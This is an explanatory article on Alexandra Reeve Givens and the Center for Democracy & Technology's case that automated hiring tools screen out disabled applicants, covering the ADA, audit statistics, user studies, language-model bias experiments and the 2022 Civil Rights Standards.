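# Alexandra Reeve Givens on AI Hiring Tools, Disability Discrimination and Employment Law

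## Givens's part in the work, and the law on hiring tests

Many employers in the United States use software to score, rank or filter job applicants before a person looks at any of them. These hiring tools assess people using a resume, a recorded interview, an online game or a questionnaire. Alexandra Reeve Givens, a lawyer who has led the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) since 2020, argues that many such tools exclude disabled people who could do the work, and that American law already forbids this. CDT is a nonprofit organization in Washington that campaigns for civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Givens is referring mainly to the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which bans disability discrimination in employment.

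Disabled Americans were far less likely than others to have a job even before AI hiring tools arrived. The Center for Democracy & Technology's central report on the subject, *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020), gives an employment rate of about 37% for disabled people, compared with 79% for everyone else. Givens worries that a tool modeled on people who already have jobs will perpetuate that gap.

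### Givens's career and her statements on hiring

Givens began as a litigator at Cravath, Swaine & Moore in New York. She was chief or senior counsel at the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2011 to 2016, according to her Aspen Ideas speaker's profile, *Alexandra Reeve Givens*. Her official biography, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT)'s *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), lists the post as chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust. She then became founding executive director of Georgetown Law's Institute for Technology Law & Policy. She joined CDT as president and chief executive on May 11, 2020, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

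Givens therefore made her first statements on hiring while at Georgetown. In January 2020, she and Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft Research pointed out in *Centering Disability Perspectives in Algorithmic Fairness, Accountability, & Transparency* (Givens and Morris, 2020) that many disabled people choose not to disclose their disabilities, which makes a tool's effect on them hard to audit. On February 6, Givens made the point to a general audience in a Slate essay, "How Algorithmic Bias Hurts People With Disabilities". She later summarized the essay for a Senate committee in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (Givens, 2023), saying it had observed that some vendors now check their tools for discrimination against women, people of color and other groups, but that these checks do not work for disability.

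Givens gave a radio interview within the week. *How AI Technology Discriminates Against Job Candidates With Disabilities* (Brisbin and Carrizal, 2020) reports her saying that video interview software compares an applicant's expressions, language and tone of voice with models of "existing, successful employees in the workforce". She said that training a model to allow for every form of disability is "really hard", partly because the data do not exist. She returned to the difficulty that April on a podcast for employers, quoted in *Screened Out Onscreen* (Moss, 2023), where she described disabled people as "a lot of smaller underrepresented populations", each with its own barriers.

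Talking to IAPP about her new job at CDT, Givens said that the debate on algorithmic fairness had for a couple of years dealt mainly with gender and race and had neglected disability. Her next big newspaper piece, "We Need Laws to Take On Racism and Sexism in Hiring Technology", appeared in the New York Times on March 17, 2021. She wrote it with Hilke Schellmann, a reporter who teaches journalism at New York University, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist there. Although the headline left out disability, the article did cover disabled applicants, as Keller (2021) makes clear in *Op-ed Proposes Measures to Mitigate Bias*. It also proposed ways to strengthen a New York City bill on bias audits.

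Givens makes the argument most fully in an episode of the podcast Keep Me Posted (2021), released on December 1. In the transcript from its producer, Spitfire Strategies, she says that a number of tools learn which traits a company's existing employees share and then screen applicants for those traits. She calls this "a recipe for perpetuating exclusion and discrimination". Eight weeks later she made the case again with Maria Town, who heads the American Association of People with Disabilities. Givens and Town (2022), in *In Our Tech Reckoning, People with Disabilities are Demanding a Reckoning of Their Own*, wrote that automated tests were "systematically – and potentially illegally" excluding disabled people. They also asked that bias audits assess the impact on disabled people just as they do for gender and race. This request is slightly at odds with the Slate essay's claim that the usual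 audits fail for disability, and the two are compatible only if an audit means more than comparing pass rates.

Givens supported the central claim, that a tool built to find people like the current staff repeats past exclusion, with two cases in her Senate testimony of March 2023. Amazon found that a resume screener it was developing marked down applicants whose resumes mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams, and dropped the project. Another resume screener gave higher scores to people named Jared who had "lacrosse" on their resumes. Both cases support the general claim, but neither concerns disability. Her argument about disability is a sensible inference from how the tools work. For example, a screener that favors applicants from the universities current staff attended may give no credit for Gallaudet, a university for deaf students, if nobody on the staff went there.

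### Who wrote the other documents

CDT's staff or coalitions wrote the longer documents, so Givens should not be credited or blamed for every sentence in them. CDT issued the December 2020 report in its own name. The opening pages name no individual author, but they credit Sarah Morris with assistance, and Aaron Konopasky and Azza Altiraifi with review and comments. Lydia X. Z. Brown, a CDT policy counsel, called it "our report" when presenting it to California's employment regulator the next spring (Brown 2021, *Statement of Lydia X. Z. Brown*). The report cites Givens's Slate essay to support one sentence, on vendors' bias audits. The staff were slightly more careful than she was, writing that such audits "likely" do not work for disability.

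Six organizations drafted the *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022): CDT, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the American Association of People with Disabilities, Upturn, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the National Women's Law Center. The list comes from *Confronting the Threat of Employment Discrimination in the Algorithmic Age* (Scherer, 2023), CDT's testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law against private employers. Matthew Scherer, CDT's senior policy counsel for workers' rights, gave that testimony on January 31, 2023. Givens testified to the Senate five weeks later. *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), CDT's follow-up report on disabled workers, lists six authors, and Givens is not among them.

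### The tools and how vendors train them

CDT's 2020 report sorts hiring tools into four kinds. It relies on vendors' websites, manuals and demonstration videos, and reports no trial of the tools on applicants.

Resume screens search for particular terms or patterns. A screen might look for honor societies, elite schools or leadership positions, as Brown explained to the California regulator, or it might count gaps between jobs against an applicant. Disabled people are less likely to have these credentials and more likely to have such gaps, often because of illness or earlier discrimination.

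Face and voice analysis software assesses recorded video interviews, in which applicants answer set questions with no interviewer present. It examines word choice, voice and, in some products, facial movement. Many autistic people and many blind people do not make typical eye contact, and people with cerebral palsy may move involuntarily or speak in ways the software handles badly. These products may not measure anyone accurately. In her Senate testimony, Givens cited a test that Schellmann and Sheridan Wall described in MIT Technology Review. A researcher answered part of an English-language interview in German, and the tool still rated her a 73% personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the company that made the tool said the algorithm had inferred her personality traits from her voice.

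Games collect reaction times and choices. In one, which supposedly shows appetite for risk, the player taps the spacebar to inflate a balloon and must stop before it bursts. Someone with a mobility impairment may tap slowly whatever their attitude to risk. In another, used as a measure of attention and impulsiveness, the player responds to red dots and ignores green ones, but a color-blind player cannot reliably tell the two colors apart.

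Trait tests are online personality questionnaires or tests of cognitive ability. Givens told Spitfire Strategies that personality tests are far more widespread than the other tools and "not particularly high tech". In her example, retail applicants rate from one to five how happy they feel when they wake up. She said that a shop assistant may have to be cheerful with customers, but that this is different from how the person feels at home in the morning, and that an honest answer may reflect depression.

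Vendors typically build the scoring the same way for every test format. The employer picks out current employees it considers successful, and they take the test that applicants will later take. The vendor also collects data on their performance at work, such as whether they hit their sales quotas. An algorithm then looks for correlations between the test results and the performance data. If the best sellers tend to test as optimistic, the tool gives applicants points for optimism. The final score in effect measures how closely an applicant resembles the successful group.

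This could go wrong for disabled applicants in particular. Say a firm trains a tool on 200 salespeople, two of whom are autistic. The correlations will almost entirely reflect the other 198, and if the two autistic employees sell well by a different route, their results will barely affect the scoring. This can happen without anyone intending it, and leaving disability out of the data does not prevent it. Proponents reply that software applies the same rules to everyone and so avoids the prejudices of individual recruiters. CDT's 2020 report grants that the tools may bring more consistency, but argues that people choose the rules and the training data, and that a flawed product harms people on a larger scale than a flawed recruiter. One vendor's facial analysis had already assessed more than a million applicants for over 100 employers.

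Estimates of how many employers use such tools vary widely. The 2020 report cited a 2017 Deloitte survey's estimate that 33% of businesses used some form of AI in hiring and other personnel work. A 2022 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, which Givens cited to the Senate, found that nearly one in four organizations used automation or AI for such purposes. More recently, the ACLU of Florida has said that seven in ten employers use automated decision-making tools in hiring. These figures can't be read as a trend, because the last one covers a broader class of software, including tools with no AI in them. But they suggest that automated screening is now common.

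The kinds of tools in use have also changed. The EEOC's tips for workers describe a chatbot that interviews applicants for a cashier's job, which does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. Researchers have begun to study large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind such chatbots. *ABLEIST* (2025) examines disability bias in hiring scenarios written by language models, and *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) looks at the newer systems from the applicant's side. Givens's objection about copying current employees does not apply directly to a language model that reads resumes, because the model need not have learned anything from the employer's own staff. Any bias against disabled people would come instead from the text the model learned from or from the employer's instructions to it.

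### Title VII and the ADA

Two federal statutes govern most hiring tests, and both apply whether or not a computer does the selecting. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company's diploma requirement and general aptitude tests kept Black workers out of its better jobs. The Court said a test has to measure "the person for the job" and not "the person in the abstract".

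In a disparate impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice falls more heavily on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the job in question and that business necessity justifies it. Even if the employer proves both, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally useful, less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

For the first stage, agencies and auditors often start with the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates and comes from the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and 100 of the men pass but only 70 of the women. The rates are 50% and 35%, and 35 divided by 50 is 0.70. Since this is below 0.80, the test warrants a closer look under the rule. A ratio above or below 0.80 does not by itself determine whether a test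 is lawful.

The ADA applies to private employers with 15 or more employees, as well as to state and local governments and employment agencies. It counts as a disability any physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits one or more major life activities", which takes in a great many medical conditions. Three of its rules bear directly on hiring tests:

- **Test format.** An employer may not use a test in a form that an impairment prevents someone from completing, unless it offers that person another way to show their ability. An interview that accepts only spoken answers is an obvious case.
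- **Screening out.** An employer may not use selection criteria that exclude, or tend to exclude, a disabled person or a class of disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- **Reasonable accommodation.** The employer must change the test or the job so that a disabled person can compete or work on equal terms, unless the change would cause the employer undue hardship.

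A separate provision of the ADA bans medical examinations before a job offer, and it can cover personality tests that use methods from clinical diagnosis. The Department of Justice has confirmed in its guidance that using hiring software can violate the ADA.

Givens disagreed when the podcast's host suggested that the ADA was out of date. She told Spitfire Strategies that the Act's wording is to some degree "more powerful" than Title VII's. She pointed to its express ban on tests that screen out or tend to screen out disabled people, and to its requirement to judge applicants on the job's essential functions, meaning its fundamental duties, taking accommodation into account.

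Givens has a good case on the text of the statutes, within limits. As Scherer noted in his testimony, the employer's defense is much the same under Title VII and the ADA, but claims begin differently. Title VII's disparate impact rule concerns groups, and in practice a claim usually requires statistics. The ADA's screening-out rule protects individuals as well as classes, so an applicant whom a test wrongly excludes can have a claim even if nobody else with the same condition applied. Title VII also has no general counterpart to the ADA's duty to accommodate disability, although it requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

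The law's strong wording has not led to many lawsuits, as Givens conceded in the same interview, because applicants often do not know what a test is measuring. Scherer, speaking for CDT, also found a weakness in the rules under the statutes. The Uniform Guidelines predate the ADA by twelve years and by their own terms do not cover disability, so an employer that checks its tests with the four-fifths rule has no equivalent federal standard for disabled applicants.

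## Checking a hiring tool against the Americans with Disabilities Act

The legal analysis in the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2020 report, which Luria and colleagues credit to Brown and two CDT colleagues, Shetty and Richardson, amounts to six questions that an employer can ask, in order, about any hiring tool. All but the fifth are based on the ADA's section on discrimination, § 12112 of the U.S. Code. The fifth is based on § 12113.

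1. Can every applicant use the format? The results must reflect the skill that the test claims to measure, and not an applicant's impaired senses, hands or speech (§ 12112(b)(7)).
2. Do applicants know enough about the test to ask for an accommodation, and does the employer give the alternative equal weight? An employer may not reject a qualified person for needing accommodation (§ 12112(b)(5)).
3. Do the criteria screen out a disabled person, or tend to (§ 12112(b)(6))?
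4. If they do, can the employer show that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity (also § 12112(b)(6))?
5. Could the applicant perform the essential functions of the job with a reasonable accommodation? If so, the employer's defense fails (§ 12113(a)).
6. Is the test in effect a medical examination (§ 12112(d)(2))?

### The red-dot game

The pymetrics game of red and green dots is supposed to measure attention and impulsiveness. It is a good test case because the company has tried to adapt it and Givens has discussed it.

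The standard version of the game fails on format because a color-blind player's score partly reflects color vision, which the game is not supposed to measure. The ADA lets an employer test a sense openly, such as color vision in electricians who must match colored wires, but that exception doesn't cover a test of attention. An employer might reply that mild color blindness does not "substantially limit" a major life activity and so is not a disability under the Act. That argument could succeed against some applicants, but it would not succeed against one who is blind or cannot press a key.

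Pymetrics offered alternative settings for color blindness, ADHD and dyslexia. CDT's 2020 report objects that these settings do not help people who cannot play the games at all, so the employer still needs another way to assess them, such as a live interview or written answers. Givens called this alternative the "plan B" in her interview with Spitfire Strategies and said vendors were not thinking about it.

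A color-blind applicant will notice the problem as soon as the dots appear, but someone with ADHD may not realize that the game scores impulsiveness, and so may not ask for an accommodation. Givens made the same point about the balloon game, where players may not know that tapping the spacebar slowly affects their result. CDT concludes that employers must explain how a tool works before applicants take it. This goes somewhat beyond the words of the statute, which requires accommodation of "known" limitations and doesn't expressly require an explanation of the test. But applicants can hardly tell an employer about a limitation if they don't know it matters.

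Applicants who ask for an alternative to an automated test may worry that the request will count against them. CDT suggests letting everyone choose between the test and an ordinary process without giving a reason. Employers could also send a share of all applicants through the ordinary process, so that going through it would not identify anyone as disabled.

The game measures the same thing whatever colors it uses. Brown told California's regulator that tests of reaction time, impulsiveness and attention are likely to be unreliable for people with ADHD, obsessive-compulsive disorder or anxiety. If an employer rejects an applicant with ADHD because they pressed the key for too many green dots, the test has screened out a disabled person.

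The employer then has to defend both the trait and the test. Givens asked how far focus and impulse control are essential functions of the job, and whether the game is the right way to test for them. A factory hiring quality inspectors has a decent case for the trait, since inspectors must concentrate for long periods, but a shop hiring sales assistants has a much weaker one. Even the factory would do better to test applicants by having them inspect a tray of sample parts. The *Title I Technical Assistance Manual*, which Corada republishes, advises that a test is most likely to predict a disabled person's performance when it closely measures the skills the job needs, and gives a typing test and a sales demonstration as examples. CDT adds, more contentiously, that a mere correlation between a trait and success at work does not justify the harm to disabled applicants.

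Even if the factory shows that attention matters, an inspector with ADHD might do the work well with shorter stints and a quieter station. Givens gave a similar example, a change in the pace of work. The game can't test whether such changes would help, because the applicant plays it without them. This is the hardest of the six questions for automated screening because it requires assessing each person individually, which employers buy these tools partly to avoid. CDT's report acknowledges the tension and advises employers to explain to the applicant how the tool produced the result and to ask whether they could do the job with an accommodation.

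CDT cites *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (Evans, 2005) on medical examinations. Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances, required employees who wanted promotion to take nine tests, including 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose psychiatric disorders. The company did not consider anyone for promotion who had more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the tests. It argued that it used the MMPI only to measure personality, with a scoring method meant for jobs, and that no psychologist interpreted the answers. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that the MMPI was still a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and its use hurt the promotion prospects of people with a mental illness.

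The court drew on seven EEOC factors, any one of which may be enough to make a test a medical examination. They include whether a health professional gives or interprets the test, whether the setting or equipment is medical, and whether the test is designed to reveal an impairment. The dot game probably isn't a medical examination by these criteria. Its design is the factor most likely to count against it, because psychologists use similar tasks to study impulse control, including in people with ADHD. A game adapted from a diagnostic test would be much riskier. The law also varies by region. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (MTTLR, 2008) describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over tests based on the MMPI, and sides with the Seventh.

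With the adapted settings and a real alternative, the dot game might be lawful for hiring factory inspectors, but it would be hard to defend for hiring sales assistants.

### Why a statistical audit cannot clear a tool

A vendor cannot skip most of this just by showing that disabled applicants pass at nearly the same rate as everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 100 of them disabled, and the test's format causes trouble for 30 of the disabled applicants but not for the other 70.

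| Applicants | Number | Pass rate | Passes | Ratio to the non-disabled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 900 | 50% | 450 | 1.00 |
| Disabled, unaffected by the format | 70 | 50% | 35 | 1.00 |
| Disabled, affected by the format | 30 | 20% | 6 | 0.40 |
| All disabled | 100 | 41% | 41 | 0.82 |

The ratio for disabled applicants as a whole is 0.82, which meets the four-fifths rule, but the applicants affected by the format pass at only 40% of the normal rate. The overall ratio obscures this problem because it includes the 70 applicants whom the format doesn't affect.

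An auditor who knew which 30 to look at would find it easily, but would first have to study the design to learn which impairments the format affects. Even a single diagnosis may be too broad a category. CDT points out that autistic people differ greatly from one another, and that the same person's disability can affect them differently from day to day.

The auditor also needs applicants to disclose their disabilities, and many won't. NBC New York cites a survey by Inclusively, a company that sells workplace accommodation software, in which 56% of disabled workers did not disclose that they needed accommodations. Applicants may be even warier because they don't have the job yet. Suppose only 20 of the 100 disabled applicants in the example disclose. If eight of them pass, the ratio is about 0.8. It is about 0.7 if seven pass and 0.9 if nine do, so one applicant's result can determine whether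 the tool meets the rule. Most employers have far fewer than 1,000 applicants for a job.

Although a bad audit result is still a useful warning, a good one doesn't prove that the tool complies with the ADA, because the law protects individuals as well as classes. California has written this into its rules, under which, as Brown noted, statistical comparisons "are not required" to show that selection criteria screen out a disabled person.

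### CDT's advice to employers and applicants

CDT therefore tells employers to examine what a tool measures and how, rather than rely on a vendor's assurance that somebody has audited it. It says employers should list the skills that each function of the job requires and test only those. For a sales job, they could assess how an applicant would make sales, rather than how hopeful the applicant feels about them. CDT also wants disabled people on the teams that design and test the tools, outside experts to look for ways the scoring could misjudge people with particular disabilities, and a way for applicants to give anonymous feedback. If the risks are too serious to fix, it says the tool may not be fit for use.

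It mainly advises applicants to record which tests the employer required, which features caused difficulty, what help would have removed the difficulty, and whether the employer offered that help. It also advises rejected applicants to ask for an explanation, and to go to a legal aid organization if they don't get a clear one. They may have grounds for a complaint to the EEOC if the employer refused a reasonable accommodation, if the test screened them out for something unrelated to the job, or if nobody considered whether they could have done the job with accommodation.

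### Disabled workers' results on practice tests

The 2020 report was based on the design of the tools, but for its follow-up, *Screened Out*, CDT had disabled people try some. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Luria and colleagues asked 17 people to take up to eight simulated hiring tests and then interviewed each for an hour. Eleven had or wanted hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. The tests included personality and judgment questionnaires, a balloon game, a game of quick arithmetic, a test of recognizing emotions in photographs, and a video interview with automated analysis of facial expressions.

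Nine of the 17 participants could not complete at least one test because of their disability. Another seven scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The arithmetic game, in which sums appear and vanish in bubbles around the screen, had the worst results. Seven people could not finish it, and nine of the ten who did scored below the fifth percentile. Most blind and low-vision participants found that their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One completed the balloon game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which few applicants would know how to do.

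Some of the low scores seemed inconsistent with participants' careers. A participant with a brain injury, who takes depositions and argues motions in court, scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games. The video interview software classified only one of 14 people as ever looking "happy". It gave that label to two of the person's nine answers and labeled the other seven "disgust". Most participants also thought it very hard to take the tests without revealing a disability, through either their results or a request for accommodation. This could give employers information that the ADA forbids them to ask for before making a job offer.

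The study is good evidence that such barriers exist, but 17 participants cannot represent all disabled workers, so it is poor evidence of how common the barriers are. No non-disabled group took the same tests under the same conditions, which matters most for the video results, since the software might detect few happy faces in any group recording answers alone. The percentile scores offer some comparison, but they came from test-preparation websites, where many users have presumably been practicing. Luria and colleagues could not confirm that the versions sold to employers were identical to the ones in the study. They also did not know how employers use the scores, so the study does not show how many participants would have missed out on a job.

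Participants disagreed about whether better design would solve the problem. Some liked being able to take tests at home or prepare an answer before recording it. Most did not think the tests' bias against disabled people could be overcome.

### Experiments on language models

Researchers can run a more controlled test of a language model by changing only what an application says about disability. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave models candidates with the same gender, race, qualifications, experience and background. They chose jobs such as cashier and software developer, where the employment gap between disabled and non-disabled people is small. The models consistently favored candidates who said they had no disability. They were also less likely to choose candidates who declined to answer, so withholding this information did not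 protect applicants.

Employers can largely avoid this effect by keeping answers about disability away from the model. Clues elsewhere in an application are harder to remove. *Screened Out* cites a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, who found that resume sorters built on OpenAI's GPT-4 were biased against candidates whose resumes listed awards or activities suggesting a disability.

The *ABLEIST* experiment was larger and examined how language models described job candidates. Researchers from Cornell, Princeton and a third group ran six models through 2,820 hiring scenarios, varying each candidate's disability, gender, nationality and caste. They scored the output on eight measures of harm, five specific to disability and three to its combination with gender or caste. One measure was tokenism, which means valuing a candidate as a symbol of diversity. Harms involving disability combined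 with gender or caste rose sharply for disabled candidates from marginalized genders and castes. But patronizing language about a candidate doesn't necessarily mean rejection, so these results are weaker evidence about who gets hired than Kamruzzaman and Kim's.

These experiments support Givens's general concern, though not her specific argument about copying an employer's current staff. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better or worse.

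### Vendors' comparison with human recruiters

Vendors answer that the alternative, a human recruiter, may be worse. Pymetrics and Arctic Shores, which both make hiring games, say their products limit bias, according to NCDJ's *Disability rights advocates are worried about discrimination in AI hiring tools*. Aon, which also sells assessments, said in a statement reported by the Daily Dot that its products follow industry best practice and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other forms of review.

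The best evidence on the vendors' side is the poor record of human hiring. CDT's 2020 report puts the employment rate for people with mental health disabilities at perhaps 20–25%, three decades after the ADA, and attributes the low rate partly to employers' false assumptions about what disabled people can do. An online test could plausibly help some disabled applicants. For example, a wheelchair user whose disability doesn't affect their typing could take an online typing test without an interviewer seeing the wheelchair. A few participants in *Screened Out* said that the tests might reduce bias when a disability did not affect performance.

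That argument does not apply to people whose disability does affect the test, who are Givens's main concern. A low employment rate also does not prove that software would choose more fairly. Luria and colleagues note that developers often rely on their own internal studies when they claim not to add bias. A fairer comparison would put the same disabled applicants through both the tool and a structured human interview, then check both sets of decisions against how well people did the job with accommodations.

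## Auditing a hiring tool under the 2022 Civil Rights Standards

In most of the United States, vendors decide whether to let an outsider audit a hiring tool and what the audit will cover. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Rights Standards for 21st Century Employment Selection Procedures* (2022), written with five other organizations, would take both decisions away from vendors. The Standards are a proposal for lawmakers and employers. An employer can follow them voluntarily, but nobody can enforce them unless a legislature or agency adopts them.

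The Standards put into practice the five principles in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Principles for Hiring Assessment Technologies*, which 26 organizations, including CDT, signed in 2020. The principles are nondiscrimination, job-relatedness, notice and explanation, auditing, and oversight and accountability. They are short and mostly state aims, while the Standards add definitions, deadlines and penalties. The coalition wrote the Standards partly because it thought that many bills then before cities and states left out the principles or undermined them.

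The Standards cover selection procedures whose results come mainly from an automated or standardized process and play some part in an employment decision. These include paper multiple-choice tests as well as software, but not a manager's unstructured interview. The Standards would still cover software that only advises a human recruiter. They apply only if a vendor sells the procedure or an employer uses it on at least 100 workers a year.

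### The audit and the applicant's rights

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy a game that tests people applying to be cashiers. Under the Standards, an auditor would first examine the chain's past employment decisions for signs of discrimination. The auditor would need a government license and have to be independent of both the chain and the vendor.

The auditor would then identify the essential functions of a cashier's job, using evidence such as how long cashiers spend on each task, and check that the game validly measures the ability to perform them. The chain's written job description would not be enough evidence by itself. The chain also could not count being available for every shift as an essential function. This restriction would help an applicant whose disability rules out night work.

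Next, the auditor would study how the vendor built the game and whether the people in its training data resemble likely applicants. The auditor would look for adverse impact, meaning a substantial gap in results between protected groups, and for neutral-looking traits that stand in for race, sex or another protected attribute. The auditor would also check separately whether any specific disability would make the game hard to use. Because this check does not rely on pass rates, it could reveal barriers that statistical audits miss.

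If the auditor found adverse impact, the chain would have to remove it or show that the game was the least discriminatory valid way to measure the skill. At an EEOC hearing in January 2023, recorded in CDIA's *Unofficial Transcript Annotated* (2023), MIT computer scientist Manish Raghavan explained why a less discriminatory option often exists. One model might be 90% accurate with a large gap between groups, and another 89.5% accurate with a much smaller gap. A developer who looks only for accuracy will pick the first model and may never notice the alternative.

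The chain would give applicants a short disclosure in plain language and attach it to its job advertisements. The disclosure would explain what the game measures, how that relates to a cashier's work, which accommodations people might need and how to request one. CDT argued in its 2020 report that the ADA already requires much of this explanation, and the Standards would explicitly require it.

Any applicant, disabled or not, could opt out of an automated test, as CDT had suggested in 2020. The chain would then have to assess that person by other means on equal terms. It would also have to tell rejected applicants which factors counted against them and let them submit corrections. A person would have to review those corrections before the decision became final.

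The chain would need a new audit at least once a year, even if the game had not changed, and in these later audits the auditor would use results from real applicants. The chain would have to publish a detailed summary of each audit on its website and file it with the enforcement agency. It would also have to keep the data and code needed for later investigations for five years or for as long as it used the game, whichever was longer.

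### Banned methods, preclearance and damages

The Standards would ban some methods outright, including any test that analyzes personality, emotional state, facial features or movements, body language, tone of voice or pace of speech. An agency could add to the list but not shorten it. The ban would prohibit most of the video analysis software that CDT described in 2020 and the personality questionnaires that Givens considers far more common. It goes further than the ADA, which lets an employer defend such a test as job-related and necessary. Under the Standards, a call center could not use software that scored pace of speech even if it had good evidence that pace mattered.

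Other automated tools would need preclearance, meaning government approval before use. The employer would have to show the agency that the tool was the least discriminatory valid method for the particular job, and approval would not protect the employer from later lawsuits. Because of a gap in the drafting, the daily fines for other violations do not apply to using a tool without preclearance, so the agency would apparently have to ask a court to stop the employer.

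Vendor and employer would be jointly liable for discrimination, so an applicant who won a lawsuit could collect the full damages from either one. An employer with fewer than 15 full-time workers would not be liable for a tool that a vendor had knowingly sold it. Each applicant who won would receive at least $500 for each unlawful practice, or their actual losses if those were higher. The minimum matters because rejected applicants often cannot prove that they would have gotten the job. For a class of 10,000 applicants, the minimum would total $5 million for a single practice. However, only the agency could act against an employer for skipping an audit.

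### Why the audit needs two statistical tests

An auditor would have to measure adverse impact with at least one test of effect size and one of statistical significance. Effect size is how large the gap is between two groups' pass rates, and the ratio in the four-fifths rule is one way to measure it. Statistical significance depends on how often chance would produce a gap that large if both groups were equally likely to pass.

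Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and 100 men and 76 women pass. The pass rates are 50% and 38%, so the ratio is 0.76, which is below four-fifths. To test significance, the auditor first combines the groups and finds that 176 of the 400 people passed, or 44%. If everyone had a 44% chance of passing, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.05. Dividing the actual difference, 0.12, by the standard error gives a z-score of about 2.4, which is above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. A gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

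The same calculation gives quite different results for smaller and larger groups:

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 76 of 200 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| 25 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 9,700 of 20,000 | 0.97 | 3.0 |

With 50 men and 50 women, the ratio is still 0.76, but chance would produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time. An auditor who used only the ratio could therefore wrongly conclude that a fair tool discriminates.

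With 20,000 in each group, the gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is small. An auditor who used only the significance test would flag it anyway. This is a practical problem because online applications have made applicant pools very large. DCI Consulting's *OFCCP Releases FAQ Guidance on Practical Significance and Validation of Selection Procedures* points out that significance tests often add no new information for pools of that size.

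The Standards don't specify what should happen when the two tests disagree. They leave the enforcement agency to define how large a disparity counts as adverse impact. In the example with 50 men and 50 women, the sensible conclusion is that the auditor has too little data, not that the tool is fair.

Raghavan told the EEOC that developers mostly use the four-fifths rule and apply it to past data before releasing a tool, so a good result may not hold for new applicants. Industrial psychologists, who design and validate employment tests, generally use several measures. *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, given on behalf of their professional society, lists the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test alongside the four-fifths rule.

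### The dispute over correlation

Many automated tools are presented as valid because their scores correlate with some measure of performance, such as sales. The 2020 principles had already rejected "mere correlations" as a justification for adverse impact. The Standards accept a correlation as evidence of validity only if the employer can also explain why the measured trait should predict the ability to do the job.

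In his testimony for CDT, Scherer gave two reasons for this rule. The first is that a tool can miss important parts of a job. His example was a resume scanner for marketing specialists. Even if the vendor trained it on thousands of resumes, it could not reliably measure interpersonal skills, because resumes contain little evidence of them.

His second reason is that a tool can reward traits that have nothing to do with the work. Some correlations are due to chance. If a vendor compares 1,000 resume terms with the sales figures of 200 employees, about 50 terms will look significant at the usual 5% level even if none is related to sales. The vendor can remove most of these by checking the results on other employees, but that will not remove traits that successful employees share because of how the company hired in the past.

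Scherer illustrated this with a tool trained on a firm's best engineers, most of them white men. It would assess other applicants less accurately, and the women and nonwhite applicants it selected might be those most like the current staff rather than the most capable. The same could happen to disabled applicants.

Tippins agreed with much of this. She testified that a correlation alone is not enough to show that a test is relevant to a job, and that employers also need a job analysis, a systematic study of what the work requires. She added that employers should not treat scores based on applicants' resemblance to "good" employees as predictions of job performance without further evidence. Her testimony is strong support for Givens's main objection because her own profession builds employment tests.

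But Tippins also called the statistical relationship between scores and performance an important source of evidence. She pointed out that some tools use hundreds or even thousands of variables, and that experts often cannot judge how each one relates to the job. She presented this as a challenge for her profession, whereas the Standards would make it unlawful to use a tool whose validity nobody can adequately assess.

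Gary Friedman, who represents employers at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, noted in *Testimony of Gary D. Friedman* that the existing Uniform Guidelines allow an employer to defend a test that is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance". This defense is a reasonable answer to a claim of race or sex discrimination, although Scherer argues that Title VII itself requires more. It is weaker against a disability claim because the guidelines do not cover disability.

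Friedman also cited evidence that algorithms can choose well. In a study of software engineers by Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School, candidates picked by an algorithm were 14% more likely than those picked by people to pass an interview and receive an offer. The algorithm also picked more women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. Passing an interview does not show that a candidate will do the job well, and Friedman's summary does not mention disabled candidates.

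Other witnesses sided with the coalition. The computer scientist Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, wanted research showing that the data used causally influence the outcome. This is stricter than the Standards, which also accept logical or theoretical reasoning. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, urged the EEOC to rule that employers cannot defend a harmful tool with correlations alone.

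Requiring an explanation has its own weakness, since people are good at inventing explanations after the fact. An employer could defend the resume screener that favored lacrosse players by saying lacrosse teaches teamwork. A compliant auditor might not ask, as a skeptical one would, why the employer hadn't measured teamwork directly.

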